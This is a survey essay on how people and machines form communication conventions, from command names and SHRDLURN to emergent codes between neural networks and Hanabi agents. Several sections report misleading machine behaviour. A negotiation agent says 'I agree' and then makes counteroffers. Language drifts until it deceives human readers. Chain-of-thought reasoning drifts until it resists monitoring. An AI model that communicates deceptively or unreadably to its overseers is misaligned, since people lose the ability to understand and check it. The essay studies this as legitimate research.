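Once people have learned a command's name, it seems to matter little which name the designer chose. In *Natural command names and initial learning* (1983), typists with no computer experience spent two hours learning small text editors. Commands with common, natural names were hardly easier to learn than the others, and even unrelated random words did little or no harm. Command names are conventions in this sense, because another word would have worked about as well. Typists had much less difficulty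 when commands that needed different syntax also had different names, so the structure of the vocabulary mattered more than the choice of words. The experiment covered only the first hours with a few commands, so its results may not apply well to larger systems.

*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) recounts a finding by Furnas and colleagues that accepting even 20 synonyms for a command would cover only about 80% of people's attempts. Accepting synonyms also creates a worse problem, because people use the same word for different commands. With 25 commands, two people who used the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. The students wrote "change" 60 times for replacing text, but also 41 times for transposing it, 30 times each for inserting and moving it, and 22 times for deleting it. An editor that took "change" to mean "replace" would be wrong for about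 two thirds of these uses, and users who didn't check might not notice the wrong edits.

Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984) tried adapting an email system to its users. They asked 67 novices to use it with no manual, menus or help. When the program didn't recognize a command, a hidden operator could translate it, so the system seemed to work. The researchers did the learning themselves, by studying the logs between sessions and adding rules that applied to every user. Before these rules had helped much, one user trying to get rid of a memo typed "destroy morale memo", "erase morale memo" and "throw away memo", and got an error each time. The first version could recognize 7% of all the commands the novices produced, and the last could recognize 76%.

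### SHRDLURN: starting with no language

Wang, Liang and Manning (2016), in *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, built a program that learns each user's language during use. In their game, SHRDLURN, a person and a computer have to rearrange stacks of colored blocks to match a goal that only the person can see, but only the computer can move the blocks. The computer starts with a set of possible actions but no word meanings.

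Each turn has four steps:

1. The person types anything at all, such as "remove red".
2. The program builds many candidate actions, gives each a score and shows the resulting block arrangements in order, with the likeliest first.
3. The person scrolls down to the arrangement they wanted and selects it.
4. The blocks move, and the program adjusts its scores to make that result more likely the next time it meets similar words.

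Internally, an action is a small formula such as remove(leftmost(with(red))), which takes the top block off the leftmost stack that has red on top. The program gives action z, after utterance x, the probability

p(z | x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, z))

Here φ lists which words and short phrases in the utterance occur with which parts of the formula, and θ holds a learned weight for each pairing. All the weights start at zero. After the person selects a result, the program changes the weights to raise the total probability of the actions that would have produced it.

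This learning rule makes a mistake that children tend to avoid. After one example of "remove red", the program has linked "remove" with the color red as well as with removing. When the person types "remove cyan", it therefore still favors removing red. Wang and colleagues added a step in which the program considers why a sensible speaker would have chosen one phrase over another. In their example, the program at first gives these probabilities:

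| Possible action | If the person types "remove red" | If the person types "remove cyan" |
|---|---|---|
| Removing red | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Removing cyan | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Someone who wanted to remove red would say "remove cyan" with probability 0.6/(0.8 + 0.6), or 43%, since "remove red" would be the better phrase. For someone who wanted to remove cyan, the probability is 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2), or 67%, as it is for the other actions. Rescaling the three numbers to add up to 1 gives 0.24 for red and 0.38 for each of the others. Removing red is no longer the program's most likely interpretation of "remove cyan", though removing cyan is still tied with the other actions.

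Wang and colleagues paid 100 people on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to play, and collected 10,223 utterances. Each game had 50 tasks and took about an hour. The players saw no sample commands, and each started with an untrained program. Most used English, one used Polish, and five invented their own languages. One invented language had commands such as "rm r" and "+ 1 3 o", which apparently meant removing red and adding orange in the first and third positions. Another used capitals and symbols, as in "mBROWN" and "RED+ORANGE^ORANGE".

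The average position of the selected result in the list shows how well each player's language worked:

| Kind of language | Examples from one player | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, consistent English | "remove the brown block", "remove all orange blocks" | 2.78 |
| Clipped English | "rem cy pos 1", "fill bn blk" | 3.01 |
| Words run together | "holdleftmost", "blueonorange" | 14.15 |
| Mostly descriptions of the desired arrangement | "brown red red orange aqua orange" | 14.32 |
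| No real language | "how are you", "gabboli", "23" | 21.7 |

The successful players used few synonyms and a consistent word order. The player who ran words together was also consistent, but the program treated each string between spaces as one word, so it could not detect the overlap between "blueonorange" and "blueonred". It could hardly learn such a code, even though the code could be perfectly clear to its inventor. Twenty-two players never taught the program a language and got through mainly by scrolling.

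Many players' commands became shorter, much as descriptions of tangrams do. "Remove the red ones" became "Remove red", and one player who had used "the" in each of the first 20 commands never used it in the last 75. Players who had alternated between "remove" and "discard" settled on "remove".

For the ten best players, the program's first guess was right 48.6% of the time, or 52.8% with the added reasoning about speakers. A version that only memorized whole commands was right 25.4% of the time. Across all 100 players, the reasoning raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 33.8%, and it could lower accuracy for less consistent players, who didn't choose their words as the program assumed.

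The program could carry out a command correctly while interpreting its words differently from the player. Several of the best players numbered the stacks by position, which the program had no way to represent. It could still respond correctly to "rem blk pos 4" by taking "pos" to mean the rightmost stack, and to "rem blk pos 1" by learning that "pos 1" meant the leftmost. These interpretations produced the right moves as long as the player referred only to the two end stacks, but a command about a middle stack could reveal the difference.

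### Voxelurn: defining new commands from old ones

Choosing from a list works only when the list is short. A box of 3 × 3 × 4 cells can be colored in 10³⁶ ways if each cell can be any of ten colors. To handle this many possibilities, *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) describes a system, Voxelurn, that let users define new commands using ones it could already interpret. Voxelurn began with a small programming language for placing colored cubes, in which a user could type "repeat 3 [add brown top]".

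The system asked for a definition when it couldn't interpret what a user typed, or when the user rejected all its interpretations. One user defined "add palm tree" as making a brown trunk, going to the top and adding leaves. The user then defined any steps the system didn't recognize, until everything was defined in terms of the original language. If a definition used an ambiguous phrase, such as "move forward", the user first had to choose one of its meanings.

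The system also generalized from definitions. Suppose a user defined "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]". The system compared the two and replaced the parts they shared with slots. One resulting rule covered any color, direction and number. Another allowed any action to be followed by "times" and a number. Some generalizations failed, as with "3 tall 9 wide white tower centered here", whose numbers didn't match those in its definition.

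All users shared one system, so a command one person defined became available to everyone. After passing a test on the original language, 42 people built 230 structures over three days. They wrote 2,495 definitions with an average of 6.5 steps, from which the system derived 2,817 rules. Users relied on the new language in 72.9% of all the commands whose results they accepted, and in 85.9% of the last 10,000. The researchers paid bonuses to people whose definitions others used, which may have encouraged users both to define commands and to use other people's.

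Users invented several short forms for "select left", including "left", "sel left" and "<". They also named whole objects, such as "deer leg back" and "music box". Such a phrase becomes a conventional signal as soon as someone defines it, because the definition determines what it does. If a user tries a paraphrase that the system can't interpret, the system prompts them to define it.

Sharing a language made ambiguity harder to control. Over the whole experiment, commands had 8.73 possible interpretations on average, compared with one in the original language. The system learned to rank these partly by who was typing and whose definitions that person tended to accept. It learned to give the lowest preference to the rules of one user, who had defined many concepts as single short words. Wang and colleagues also had to stop people from redefining the original language, because earlier redefinitions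 had made "red" mean many different colors, and the confusion spread to every command built on it.

*ANPL* (2023), a paper on a later system for programming in natural language, treats Voxelurn as the system's closest predecessor but criticizes it for depending on a specialized programming language. The ANPL system accepts unrestricted natural language and works with Python, a general-purpose language.

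### When the person has to find the machine's code

In SHRDLURN, the program learned the player's words, but the players changed their language too. People also pick up a computer's words even when they don't need to. Brennan describes experiments in which users questioned what they thought was an automatic database. When someone asked which college a person attended, the system might answer correctly but say "school". At the next opportunity, 37% of people typing and 58% of people speaking switched to the system's word. If the system first asked, "by college, do you mean school?", the figures rose to 94% and 88%.

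A machine's code is harder to learn when it isn't made of words. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, studied a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while the robot works out what they are reaching for and helps. If a notepad lies next to a marker, a person who wants the notepad will naturally push the joystick straight toward it, which leaves the robot unsure which of the two they want. The robot's convention might be that up means the notepad and down means the marker, though the reverse would work equally well.

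Jonnavittula and Losey describe this as a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, in which a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows. The robot's convention is a model π(a | s, θ), the probability that a person with task θ will give joystick input a when the arm is in position s. After each input, the robot updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ π(a | s, θ) × b(θ)

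An unusual input can be more informative than a natural one. Suppose a robot expects a straight push with probability 0.4 from someone who wants the notepad and 0.3 from someone who wants the marker. If it starts out considering both goals equally likely, a straight push raises the probability it assigns to the notepad from 50% to 0.4/0.7, or 57%. Suppose it expects a push to the far side of the notepad with probability 0.2 from someone who wants the notepad and 0.05 from someone who wants the marker. That push is rarer, but it raises the probability of the notepad to 0.2/0.25, or 80%.

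The robot knows its own model, so it can calculate which input would have been clearest, and it shows the person by moving the arm that way. It takes the task θ* that currently seems most likely and chooses the motion a with the highest value of

π(a | s, θ*) / Σ π(a | s, θ)

where the sum runs over all the possible tasks. The motion must also satisfy V(s) − Q(s, a) ≤ ε. V is the best total reward the robot could get on that task from its present position, and Q is what it would get if it made this motion first and then did its best. The designer sets ε, the largest sacrifice allowed for the sake of teaching. At zero the robot only helps, and at very high values it only demonstrates. The arm's actual movement blends the robot's motion with the person's input. All this depends on the robot's first guess, since a robot that has guessed the wrong object will demonstrate the signal for the wrong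 object.

In theory, the robot's demonstrations can save people a lot of trial and error. If people have to find the right input themselves, the expected number of wrong inputs grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions. The proof that this number stays below a fixed limit with demonstrations assumes that people copy what the robot shows them.

Jonnavittula and Losey tested this with 27 people in three groups. One group had to work out the code by noticing when the robot helped. Another received written descriptions, such as pushing "left and down" for the notepad. The third used the robot that exaggerated its movements. In the first task, people reached for a soup can or a notepad, and a trial counted as a success if they completed it with fewer joystick inputs than average. The group with the exaggerating robot did significantly better than the trial-and-error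 group in all three arrangements of the objects. It did better than the group with written descriptions only in the two arrangements where the objects were closer together.

A later task used a much more arbitrary code. Small left-and-right movements of the joystick meant "open the drawer", and larger ones meant "reach for the soup can". Again, the group that saw demonstrations did significantly better than the other two. But fifteen crowdworkers had written the descriptions, so clearer instructions from the robot's designers might have narrowed the gap.

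The lesson did not carry over to a new arrangement of the objects, where people steered the arm without assistance. Their inputs were only 2% to 4% more informative than before, whichever group they had been in. They may have seen no reason to exaggerate for a robot that was only following the joystick. Eight of the nine people with the exaggerating robot understood its code after one or two interactions. The ninth never did, and pushed the joystick the opposite way to cancel the robot's movements, apparently mistaking the demonstration for interference.

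### Who pays for the learning

These systems differ in who has to do the work and in whether anyone else benefits:

| System | Main cost | Who benefits later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed command names | Each user memorizes the designer's words | That user |
| The adapted email program | Designers study sessions and add rules | All new users |
| SHRDLURN | Each player picks out the right result after every command | That player |
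| Voxelurn | Early users learn a programming language and write definitions | The whole community |
| The robot arm | Each user learns the robot's code, and the robot makes small detours to show it | That user |

Making users learn the code can work well for a small system they use often, as the 1983 paper acknowledges. It is unreasonable for a large system that people use occasionally. Some AI coding assistants have special keywords, and learning a few of those takes little effort, but nobody could memorize a fixed phrase for everything they might ask an assistant to do.

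Even when the machine does the learning, the user has to provide evidence of what they meant. SHRDLURN's players did this by inspecting the possible results before the program acted. This was tedious, but it caught most misreadings at once. If the program had carried out its first guess, it would have been wrong almost half the time, even with the ten best players. An assistant that acts immediately saves its user this step, but the user has to find any mistakes afterwards.

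*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) applies a similar idea to an AI agent built on a language model. The agent learns from a user's instructions, suggestions and corrections over several sessions. A separate component turns the user's behavior into written criteria for judging the work, which the user can read and correct. A SHRDLURN player had no such record, so could not have discovered that the program interpreted "pos" as "rightmost" until a command went wrong.

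## Neural networks that invent their own codes

In SHRDLURN and Voxelurn, a person supplied the language and the program learned it. When both partners are neural networks, they can communicate without words that a person would recognize. Even networks that start with English may come to use its words differently if training rewards them only for getting the task right.

### Training two networks to communicate

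Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, turned Lewis's signaling game into a game about photographs. They used 463 everyday concepts, such as cats, apples and cars, with 100 photographs of each. A round has five steps:

1. The program draws photographs of two different things and makes one of them the target. An image-recognition network, trained beforehand, turns each photograph into a list of numbers.
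2. The sender, a small neural network, receives both lists and knows which is the target.
3. The sender gives every symbol in a fixed vocabulary a probability, and one symbol drawn at those odds goes to the receiver. The vocabulary has 10 or 100 symbols.
4. The receiver, another small network, gets the symbol and the two lists in random order. It scores how well each list matches the symbol and picks a photograph.
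5. Both networks get 1 point if the receiver picked the target and 0 if not.

The shared score is the only guidance the networks get. After each round, a standard training rule changes a network's internal weights in proportion to

R × ∇ log p(choice)

Here R is the reward, p is the probability the network gave to the choice it made, and ∇ is the direction of change that would make that choice more likely. As in the urn model, success reinforces whatever the players just did. Changing an urn affects only one state or signal, but a network uses the same weights for every photograph, so each round also changes how it responds to the other photographs.

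The pairs learned to pick the right photograph 99% to 100% of the time, even though some senders used only two of their 100 available symbols and the photographs showed 463 kinds of object. These senders must have chosen a symbol by comparing the two photographs, much as a person would in saying "the brighter one" or "the darker one". If each symbol had instead named a fixed half of the photographs, both photographs would have had the same name in about half the rounds. The receiver would have had to guess in those rounds, for an overall success rate of about ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

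Lazaridou and colleagues nevertheless found signs that the symbols matched ordinary categories, such as mammals or weapons. They grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most for them, then measured the share of objects that belonged to their group's most common category. The share was 46% in the best run of the basic game, compared with 19% for randomly assigned symbols. The two-symbol codes seemed to roughly separate living from nonliving things. The researchers took this as evidence that the symbols captured general properties of the objects.

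### Communicating about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game, trained networks to play it with photographs, and then tested them on pairs of random noise images. The receiver still picked the right image 95% of the time. In a harder version, the sender and receiver were trained on different photographs of the same concepts, so the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. This should have forced them to rely on what dogs have in common, but the receiver still chose correctly for 87% of the noise pairs.

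Noise doesn't depict objects, so the networks must have been using some low-level property of the input. Such a property can still differ between, say, typical photographs of animals and of tools, which would explain why the symbols had corresponded to categories better than chance. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target in a noise pair, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time, as one would expect if the symbols expressed comparisons between the two items.

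The networks' internal representations had also changed together. The sender and receiver represented almost the same similarities between photographs, with a correlation of 0.98, but each one's correlation with the original image data was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados, which had been similar in the original data (0.82), became dissimilar in the sender's representations (−0.27). The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. Bouchacourt and Baroni compare this to a conceptual pact. The comparison partly holds, but two people who end up with "martini" for a tangram began with a description that a stranger could follow, whereas the networks did not.

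Lazaridou and colleagues had already tried tying the symbols to English. The sender alternated between playing the game and learning to label photographs with 100 ordinary names, each with its own symbol. The researchers then showed people the sender's word with pairs of new pictures, most of which contained none of the labeled things. People chose the right picture 68% of the time; guessing would have given 50%. All ten people who saw "dolphin" chose a picture of the sea. This worked largely because people could work out why someone might use the word.

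### Codes with reusable parts

Someone who knows "purple" and "square" can understand "purple square" without having seen one. Languages that build meanings from reusable parts like this are compositional. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) investigates what it takes for networks to develop such a code.

In their game, an answerer sees one of 64 objects, which differ in color, shape and line style, with four possibilities for each. A questioner cannot see the object but has to report two of its attributes, such as its color and shape. The questioner sends a symbol and the answerer replies with one, they do this once more, and the questioner guesses. The networks trained on 80% of the objects, and the researchers tested them on the rest:

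| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Keeps the first exchange | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Keeps the first exchange | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | Forgets the first exchange | 100% | 74.4% |

When each network had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. The networks therefore had no shared pair for a new object.

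The questioner network encoded the whole task in its first symbol, and the answerer's two replies could be interpreted only together. Three questions and twelve answers were exactly enough for a compositional code, with one question for each attribute and one answer for each of the twelve colors, shapes and styles. But two replies from twelve symbols allow 144 combinations, and each task has only 16 possible answers, so many non-compositional codes could also work.

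A compositional code appeared only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory. The answerer then had to treat each question separately, so the questioner had to ask about one attribute at a time. The questioner came to use one symbol to ask for the shape and another to ask for the color, and the reply "1" to the color question always meant blue. Kottur and colleagues had to find these restrictions by blocking one unwanted code after another. All three codes were perfect on the training objects, so nobody could have distinguished them by their training scores.

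### Long messages for common things

People tend to use short words for things they mention often, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues found in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) that neural networks can do the opposite. In their experiment, a speaker network had to tell a listener network which of 1,000 inputs it had received, using a message of up to 30 symbols. The most common input appeared 1,000 times as often as the rarest.

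The pairs that succeeded gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message length, weighted by frequency, was 29.4 symbols. The same average is 3.7 for English words and 2.3 for the shortest possible code.

To find out why, Chaabouni and colleagues looked at networks before any training. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages, but untrained listeners could more easily tell apart the messages that trained pairs used, because these produced more distinct internal states than shorter codes did. Training did not penalize length, so nothing pushed the speaker toward shorter messages. This corresponds to setting w = 0 in the formula from Hawkins and colleagues' model of human speakers, so that only being understood affects the speaker's choice of message.

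Chaabouni and colleagues then added a penalty to the error that training tries to minimize:

new error = old error + α × message length

With α at 0.5, the average length fell to 7.2 symbols and the most common inputs got the shortest messages. But fewer pairs learned to communicate, and with α above 1 the researchers could not train any successfully. People save effort by typing a short request like "tidy this up", but a network gains nothing from short messages unless its designers penalize long ones.

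### When English stops being English

Networks that already know English may gradually start using it differently if further training rewards only success at a task. Researchers call this language drift, and it means that starting with English does not guarantee a code people can read.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Mike Lewis and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that bargained over books, hats and balls. The agents learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practiced against each other for points. When both agents kept learning from practice, they diverged from human language. The researchers therefore stopped updating one agent, and after every four updates from practice they gave the other an update from the human negotiations.

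That kept the sentences fluent, but the most successful version would open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that, because such openings usually came at the end of a negotiation in the human data, it predicted that they would help an offer succeed. Freezing the partner also led the agent to learn tactics that suited that partner. It reached a deal in 94% of negotiations with the frozen agent but only 57% with people, who often walked away from its repeated demands. An agent that only imitated people reached a deal with them 77% of the time.

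Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured drift in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One agent translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward was the log probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, so it wasn't rewarded for good English. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

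One English message read "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table", but the second agent still translated it into a German sentence about an older man looking at the table. In another run, the agents used "punk" to mean "child". The word appeared in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human translation had "child", though nothing in the training data connected the two words. Someone reading only the German would not have noticed that the English was misleading.

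Only about two of the eight points gained came from letting the English drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the first agent, so that the English could not change, and trained only the second, the German output still scored 22.4. The other six or so points therefore came from the second agent's practice with captions.

### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished three kinds of drift, using a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes:

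- Structural drift makes the language ungrammatical. One speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept going.
- Semantic drift leaves the grammar intact but changes what words refer to. For a tent on the ground, a speaker produced "the tent is in the tree".
- Pragmatic drift leaves a message that is fluent and true, but the trained listener gets something from it that a person would not.

In one example, a speaker network described one of two scenes with "Mike has a hat", although Mike had a hat in both. A person could only guess which one was meant, but the listener network trained with that speaker chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the two networks might have been using the sentence to mean that the hat was yellow, or that the picture was darker.

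One experiment tested whether pragmatic drift could occur alone by letting a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target. When the networks' image processing was fixed, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When it could change during training, the listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. Checks on grammar and accuracy would have missed this modest loss, because every message was still a correct sentence written by a person. The problem appeared only when people tried to use the captions.

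### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies give the agents a second reason to stay close to ordinary language. Lee and colleagues added a reward for English that a separate language model found likely:

R = log p(correct German | English) + β × log p(English)

The number β sets how much the second term counts. With a language model trained on captions, the English score recovered from 12.4 to about 25. But a fluent message can still be irrelevant. Lee and colleagues point out that "democracy is a political system" would satisfy this rule as a message about two elephants and a lion. Adding a reward for English that matched the picture raised the score to 26.2. The German score also rose, to 27.9, so in this game the constraints helped with the task too.

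Another common remedy penalizes the trained model for moving away from the original one. For a message that the original model would produce with probability p₀ and the trained model with probability p, the penalty is proportional to log(p/p₀). The average of this quantity over the trained model's messages is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman compared it with other approaches on their harder pairs of scenes:

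| How the speaker learned | Success with the listener from training | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only, with no English | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Human captions, then rewards | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and rewards together | 94% | 71% |
| Rewards only for choosing among 20 generated captions | 83% | 86% |

All three methods that used rewards to change a captioning model made it communicate better with its own partner but worse with people, and the KL penalty only partly offset this decline. The last method worked best with people because it left the captioning model unchanged and learned only which of its sentences to use. However, this limits the speaker to sentences the captioning model generates, and a more general language model might not generate any suitable ones.

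*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) proposed repeatedly training fresh copies of the agents to imitate the old ones. The agents' language drifted less with this method than with an added reward for likely English.

### Drift in reasoning models

These experiments used small networks, but drift has also appeared in large language models that reason before they answer. Developers train these models on problems with checkable answers and reward them for correct answers. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and uses that text to reach its answer. The model is in effect both the sender and the receiver of the text, and a person reading it is an outsider.

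Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the unusual and apparently nonsensical language in these chains of thought. They prove that this kind of training allows unlimited drift, while training on examples does not. In their experiments, drift arose when the task was new to the model, so training could not simply draw out an existing ability. This fits the older results, since a model that must find a new way to solve a problem is more likely to find a new way to write about it.

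Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the expected reward. They conclude that, for the hardest new tasks, developers cannot make chains of thought easier to monitor without making the models perform worse. Lee and colleagues' translators did better with constraints, but their task was an ordinary one for which good English was already a good solution, and the constraints added useful information about captions and pictures.

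Contact with people may have the opposite effect on a code. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) gave pairs a language of made-up words, such as "watopo", for pictures that varied in shape, color and number. They compared fifteen pairs of people, fifteen pairs of a person and the language model Llama 3 70B, and pairs of models. The model learned from a list of words in its prompt, not by changing its weights, and the program updated the list whenever the model produced a new label.

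Pairs of people, pairs of models, and mixed pairs all learned to communicate reliably. The languages of two models had less variety and more often used the same word for different pictures. The mixed pairs' languages were more like those of two people, which suggests that the model adapted to the person's preferences.

### Conventions in groups of language models

Language models can also settle on conventions with each other, without training during the game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a model in a group and paired them at random. Each copy in a pair picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. A copy could see its last five rounds, but its prompt didn't mention the group.

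With three of the four models tested, whole groups agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds per copy. The fourth, the older Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. The shared letter is a convention in the sense used here, because any other letter would have worked as well.

Barrie and Törnberg object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models may have seen this well-known game in their training data, and that the results would look the same if they had. Ashery and colleagues argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that remembering the game is not enough, because the copies must adapt to whatever choices they encounter. They had also obtained similar results with reworded prompts and with random strings in place of letters. Knowledge of the game could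 well explain why a copy switches to its partner's letter after a mismatch, but it is less able to explain which letter the group ends up with.

Groups favored some letters over others, so the entropy of the outcome, on O'Connor's measure, is below the 3.3 bits that an even choice among ten letters would give. Groups showed this bias even when a single copy of the model had no detectable preference. Given a choice between Q and M, Llama 3.1 first picked M 50.8% of the time. After a match it nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched.

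The bias appeared on the third choice, so testing one copy on its first choice would have missed it. A copy that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, next picked M 85% of the time. A copy that had failed with Q and then M picked Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the possible histories, the third choice was M 56% of the time, and each match then made M more likely to succeed again.

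Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a group would abandon a letter it had agreed on. They added copies that always used the other letter and increased their share until the rest switched. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% had been enough to change a group's convention. With the models, the necessary share ranged from 2% for Llama 3, which is one copy in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. It also depended on the letter, since groups more readily gave up the one they were less inclined to choose. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on Q switched to M without any committed copies.

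## Hanabi players with incompatible hint conventions

Two agents that learn together can develop a code that nobody else understands, and this may not show in their scores until one of them gets a new partner. Researchers have studied the problem closely in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on each other's hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI, both for teams that train together and for players who have never met.

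### One hint with two meanings

Hanabi players can see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, and each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a stack in each color, in order from 1 to 5, and scores one point for each card stacked, for a maximum of 25.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, which the team mostly regains by discarding. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses that card and one of its three lives. Losing all three lives ends the game, usually with a score of zero.

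Hints are too scarce to describe every card, so players want each one to convey more than its literal content. Suppose only the 1 is on the green stack, and Ana tells Ben that his middle card is green. Ben can see no other green cards, so his could be any of the remaining nine, two of which are 2s. If he takes the hint literally, his card has a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of being the 2 that goes on the stack next. If he and Ana both use color hints to mean "play this", he can be sure it is a 2.

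But the card is the green 5, and Ana uses color hints to mean "keep this". Ben plays it, the team loses a life, and because the deck has no other green 5, the best possible score falls to 24. Ana's hint was true and legal, and Ben followed his own convention. The opposite mismatch is harder to notice. If the card were a green 2, and Ana meant "play this" while Ben took the hint to mean "keep this", he would hold on to a useful card.

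Trained agents have used both conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that often hinted a color to make its partner save a card. For the agents studied in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), a color hint mostly meant that the card was safe to play.

### The lever game

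Researchers usually train Hanabi agents by self-play, in which an agent practices with a copy of itself. They also use "self-play" to mean testing an agent with its training partner. Testing it with an agent from a separate training run is called cross-play.

Hu and colleagues (2020) use a lever game to show how the two can conflict. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever from the first nine, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. Nothing distinguishes the first nine, so strangers who each pick one of them at random match 1/9 of the time and score 0.11 on average. If both choose the tenth, they score 0.9. The tenth would still be the better choice if it were worth only 0.2.

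Self-play leads agents away from that choice, because a pair that trains together can settle on any of the nine better levers and earn the full point every time. In the experiments, self-play agents earned the full point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

In Hanabi, agents trained with a self-play method called SAD averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves, but 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted a particular color to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean it should play its second card.

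### Training with shuffled colors

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, prevents the two players from relying on the same arbitrary labels during training. It looks for the strategy with the highest value of

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, J is their expected score, and φ is a relabeling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can swap any of the nine identical levers. A player who always pulls the third lever matches their partner in only a ninth of the relabelings, so the average score is 0.11. The odd lever stays the same under every relabeling, so players who choose it score 0.9.

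Hanabi's five colors are interchangeable and can be rearranged in 5! = 120 ways, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains, and in training each player sees them in a separately shuffled order. Suppose an agent starts hinting "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023). Its partner sees the hint as blue in only 24 of the 120 arrangements, or a fifth of the time, so the convention usually fails.

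Shuffling the colors doesn't remove a convention that treats all colors alike. One Other-Play agent, for example, used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card". Conventions about numbers can also survive, because the numbers have a fixed order and can't be swapped. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) later extended Other-Play to learned equivalences that go beyond relabeling.

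Adding Other-Play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the SAD agents instead to predict whether their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07. Some of the success of the best Other-Play agents therefore comes from the prediction task, which encourages agents to rely on what they know about their cards.

### Taking hints literally

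Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, took a more direct approach. Their agent works out what it might be holding as if its partner's past moves had been random. Its belief in a possible hand h after a hint is

b(h) ∝ P(h) × π₀(hint | h)

P(h) is the probability of the hand given the visible cards and the literal content of the hint, and π₀ is the strategy the agent assumes its partner followed. A random partner would be equally likely to give the hint for any hand it fits, so the last term doesn't change the relative probabilities of those hands. If Ben assumed a random partner, he would put the chance of a green 2 at 2/9. Under the "play this" convention, the last term would be zero for every other green card, so he would be certain he held a green 2.

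The agent does expect its partner to play sensibly from then on. Otherwise it would have no reason to give hints, since a partner who always moved at random couldn't use them.

In a small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or quit and gain 1 point. If they share a code for the light with probability q, and otherwise have opposite codes, using the light earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average. Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5, so the light is the better choice only if q is above 75%. Self-play agents used the light, gaining 10 points with about half their partners and losing 10 with the rest, while the Off-Belief agents removed the wall.

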